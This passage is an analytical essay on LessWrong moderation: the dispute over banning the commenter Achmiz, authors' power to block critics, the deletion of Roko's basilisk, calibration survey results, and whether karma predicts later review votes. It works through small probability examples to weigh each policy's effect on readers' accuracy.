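Davis's example is a dispute about a 2018 post whose author said that his explanation of yeast would help readers make hard cider from apples. Achmiz replied by citing instructions according to which simple methods give poor results. Habryka uses the exchange to illustrate a damaging pattern of commenting. Davis points out that Habryka never addresses whether the explanation would have enabled anyone to make good cider.

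Davis considers the difference in effort between critics and authors irrelevant. Critics usually have less work to do because checking a claim is often easier than producing one. An author who wants to know the truth benefits when a question exposes a mistake, and readers can downvote a question that isn't worth answering. Davis compares a persistent critic to someone who checks other people's work for free.

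Davis is right that the effort needed to answer an objection doesn't affect whether it is true. But a moderator also has to consider which posts people will write in future. Suppose authors publish 100 posts a month, of which 70 are sound and 30 are seriously wrong, and each wrong post does as much harm as a sound one does good. The net benefit equals that of 40 sound posts. If an exposed post does neither good nor harm, a critic who exposes 10 of the wrong posts raises the net benefit to 50. If the critic also drives away authors at random, readers are still better off as long as fewer than 20% of authors leave. That limit is lower if the best authors leave first, and higher if the careless ones do. Neither Habryka nor Davis provides figures that would show whether LessWrong was above or below the limit.

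Davis checked some of the evidence that authors were leaving. Habryka had named five authors, including himself, and mentioned dozens of others. Davis asked one of the five, the blogger Scott Alexander, who said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not recall any personal experience with him. Another of the five had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz, at first negative, had become positive. Habryka replied that he was relying on conversations from years earlier, and Alexander later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory.

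Other authors confirmed that they found the comments unpleasant, and one said he had withheld a post because of them. Davis considers this the only unambiguous case of Achmiz discouraging an author from posting. Davis's check weakens the claim that many leading authors stayed away, but it can't rule out that less prominent people left without telling anyone. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors. Davis answers that if the comments seriously harmed authors, we should expect complaints, so a lack of complaints would be evidence against such harm.

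Davis and Habryka also disagree about what readers should infer from an author's silence. Achmiz had written that if an author ignores a simple request for clarification, people should assume the author is ignorant. He later explained that someone else could supply the answer, and that people were free to ignore comments they thought unproductive. Davis defends the basic inference because authors without an answer are more likely to stay silent.

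How much readers can learn from an author's silence depends on how often authors answer the questions they can. Suppose authors can answer 80% of the questions they receive. If they reply to half of those they can answer, a reader who sees no reply should lower the chance that the author has an answer from 80% to about 67%. If authors are so busy that they reply to only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 78%. Silence is therefore less informative when authors receive more questions than they have time to answer, and readers who don't allow for this will judge them too harshly.

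### Blocking one critic or banning him everywhere

Davis argues that a site-wide ban was unnecessary because authors could already block Achmiz from their own posts, and eight had done so. Habryka replies that Achmiz publicly criticized authors who used this power, which discouraged others from using it. Davis considers those comments reasonable. For example, a blocked critic may want readers to know that he can no longer reply, so that they don't mistake his silence for agreement.

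The two remedies harm the accuracy of readers' beliefs in different ways. A block keeps the critic from commenting on the posts of authors who don't want him, and those authors may be the ones who most need correction. A site ban keeps him out of every discussion, including those where the author would welcome him. Davis says that when he can't explain an idea to Achmiz, he takes it as a sign that he doesn't understand it well enough himself. Davis can still consult Achmiz privately, but other readers won't see the exchange.

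The computer engineer Wei Dai, a long-time LessWrong member, opposes giving authors any power to block. He argued shortly before the ban that strong criticism almost always offends because it implies that the author deserves less respect, so an author who removes only "offensive" comments will remove some of the most important objections. He also thinks few people can resist silencing their critics when they have both the power and a socially acceptable excuse.

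Dai cited his own experience as an author as evidence. He had sometimes dismissed a critical comment as poor, then reread it after noticing that other people had upvoted it, and found that it had a point. If he had deleted such comments on first reading, he and his readers would have lost the correction. Votes are an imperfect safeguard, since the experiments on herding suggest that people sometimes follow a score that is wrong. But a comment that stays visible can still persuade someone later.

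One moderator thought LessWrong would usually recover from abuse of this power. If an author deleted several decisive criticisms, he expected the critics to publish them together in a new post, which might score higher than the original. If the only critic left the site instead, moderators might take away the author's power and invite the critic back. Dai replied that no written guidelines explained when moderators would intervene. Readers therefore can't tell how far to trust a thread without objections.

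The moderators and Dai agree that few authors use the power, which limits both its benefits and its harms. Habryka thinks LessWrong would be better if more authors felt comfortable using it. Dai takes the low use as a sign that votes and site moderators already do most of the moderating. Either could be right, because nobody has compared the accuracy of similar posts by authors who do and don't block critics.

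Moderators also have to decide how much discussion of their own decisions to allow. After the ban, a member posted a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. It had 48 karma from 19 votes, but Habryka took it out of the site's listings and moved it to a comment under his announcement. He had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement and wanted to prevent the same argument from restarting in many places. Davis objects that this let one side choose where the other could make its case. Few readers were likely to find the question there, and the answer mattered to one of Habryka's premises. Davis's own 18,000-word reply did appear on LessWrong as a separate post.

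### Removing an idea as a hazard

Moderators occasionally remove an argument because they think reading it could do harm. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because it supposedly threatened only those who had heard of it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject on the site for about five years.

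Yudkowsky later explained that he had not accepted the argument but had worried that some version of it might work. He thought it wrong to publish an idea that might endanger readers. This justification applies even to well-written posts and is, if anything, stronger when the argument is sound, so a policy of removing hazardous ideas may hide true claims on purpose.

The policy could still be right if the harm is large enough, but it makes readers' beliefs harder to correct, because nobody can publicly refute an argument they aren't allowed to discuss. Readers may also take the removal as evidence that moderators find the argument convincing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a frightening argument is sound, and expects moderators to delete 90% of sound ones and 30% of unsound ones. If the moderators delete the argument, the reader should raise that estimate to about 14%.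 A clear rebuttal under the original post would have lowered it.

The ban also failed to contain the idea, which spread widely outside LessWrong. Many outsiders came to believe that LessWrong's members took the threat seriously, and members could not easily correct them on the site. The ban may have spared some readers distress in the meantime. Nobody seems to have measured what members believed about the argument before and after Yudkowsky deleted it, so the effect on their accuracy is unknown. The case suggests that a moderator who wants to contain a hazardous idea should consider how much attention removing it will attract.

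### What surveys show about calibration

LessWrong's members have run surveys of the community since 2009, and some test calibration. In the 2014 survey, people answered ten general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as Norse gods and the densest planet, and gave the probability that each answer was right. One member then compared the number of questions people expected to get right with the number they got right.

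| Group | People | Expected number correct | Actual number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the analysis | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 |
| Had read LessWrong's core essays | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Had at least 1,000 karma | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 |
| Had high scores on standardized tests | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 |
| Had attended a workshop on reasoning | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 |

Respondents were slightly overconfident overall. Those with at least 1,000 karma knew a little more and were a little over a third as overconfident as the whole group. This is some of the only evidence that karma on LessWrong correlates with personal accuracy, and it slightly supports weighting votes by karma.

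But the advantage is small. One question, about the best-selling video game, could account for all of the high-karma group's remaining overconfidence. On a second measure, that group barely differed from the full sample. When stated probability rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of being right rose by 9.2 points in the high-karma group and 9.1 in the full sample. People with high test scores did about as well as people with high karma, so general ability may explain the difference.

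The survey's organizer had judged the same data much more harshly. He called respondents horrendously underconfident on easy questions and horrendously overconfident on hard ones, and found veterans no better than newcomers. On the video game question, only 44% of the people who said they were 100% sure were right.

Another member pointed out a flaw in sorting questions by difficulty after people have answered them. Someone who is 80% confident in each of ten answers and gets eight right is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher then labels the eight questions they got right easy and the other two hard, they look underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones. The effect is weaker when difficulty is based on how everyone did, but it still exaggerates underconfidence and overconfidence. Calibration over the whole set of questions is a fairer measure, although ten questions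 are too few to test it well.

A 2024 survey of 279 people found average Brier scores of about 0.20 to 0.23 in different parts of the community, a little better than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to every question. The survey's organizer did not know whether differences of that size were meaningful, and Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

None of this shows how moderation affected accuracy. The surveys had no comparison group under different rules, and LessWrong's moderators and voters don't suppress dissent on general-knowledge questions. Someone who is well calibrated on questions about Norse gods can still be badly wrong about AI. Respondents also chose to take part, and their numbers fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 279 in 2024. People who had been banned or had left in frustration were probably among the least likely to respond.

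### Karma and later judgment

Other members have compared a post's original karma with what people thought of it years later. In LessWrong's review of its posts from 2018, the correlation between karma and review votes was 0.36 across about 75 finalists, so karma accounted for about 13% of the variation in votes. The member who made the calculation said reviewers had heavily downvoted one post because of its author. Without that post, the correlation was 0.43 and karma accounted for about 18% of the variation.

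The relationship was fairly clear up to about 150 karma and much weaker above that. One member saw this as a weak sign of herding. But the comparison covers only posts that reached the review's final vote, which leaves out most poor posts and tends to make the correlation look weaker. LessWrong also introduced separate normal and strong votes in June 2018, so karma meant something slightly different before and after.

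If people downvoted the post in the review because they disapproved of its author, reviewing it in hindsight did not remove their bias. Whether an author has behaved badly may matter to a community, but it doesn't determine whether what they wrote is true.

*Karma Police* compared karma on the EA Forum with the results of the Decade Review, in which users rated older posts from −9 to +9. The rankings of the top 150 posts in the review and the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, had a correlation of 0.47. However, more than half of the 150 posts were missing from the karma list, and the analysis gave each an arbitrary rank of 1,000. The correlation depends partly on that choice, so the number of missing posts is more informative.

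The post's author suspects that karma favors broad subjects that most members can understand over specific criticisms that are hard to check. This would put expert dissent at a disadvantage even if no voter disliked disagreement. The comparison can't test this idea because it did not separate critical posts from others. Karma may also serve casual users well, if they prefer accessible posts.

Both reviews measure later opinion, so a mistaken post may keep its high reputation as long as members share the mistake. *Karma Police* suggests ranking new posts by forecasts of how well they will do in the next review. This might reduce the influence of early votes, but it would reward posts for matching the community's future opinion, whether or not that opinion was correct.

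*Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* looks at disagreement among EA Forum voters. It measures a post's controversy by the number of votes and the balance between upvotes and downvotes. If all votes carry equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same net score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, although only the first divided its readers. A measure of controversy could help people find disputed posts that a net score hides, but it doesn't show which side was right.

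None of these surveys, reviews and karma analyses compares the accuracy of people's beliefs under different moderation rules. Researchers could come closer by scoring predictions from LessWrong's archive, which still contains many comments that voters pushed below zero. They could collect the testable predictions in those comments and in high-scoring comments from the same threads, then calculate Brier scores once the outcomes were known. If the unpopular predictions did as well as the popular ones, votes would be a poor guide to accuracy on those questions. The comparison would still leave out predictions that moderators deleted or that members decided not to post.
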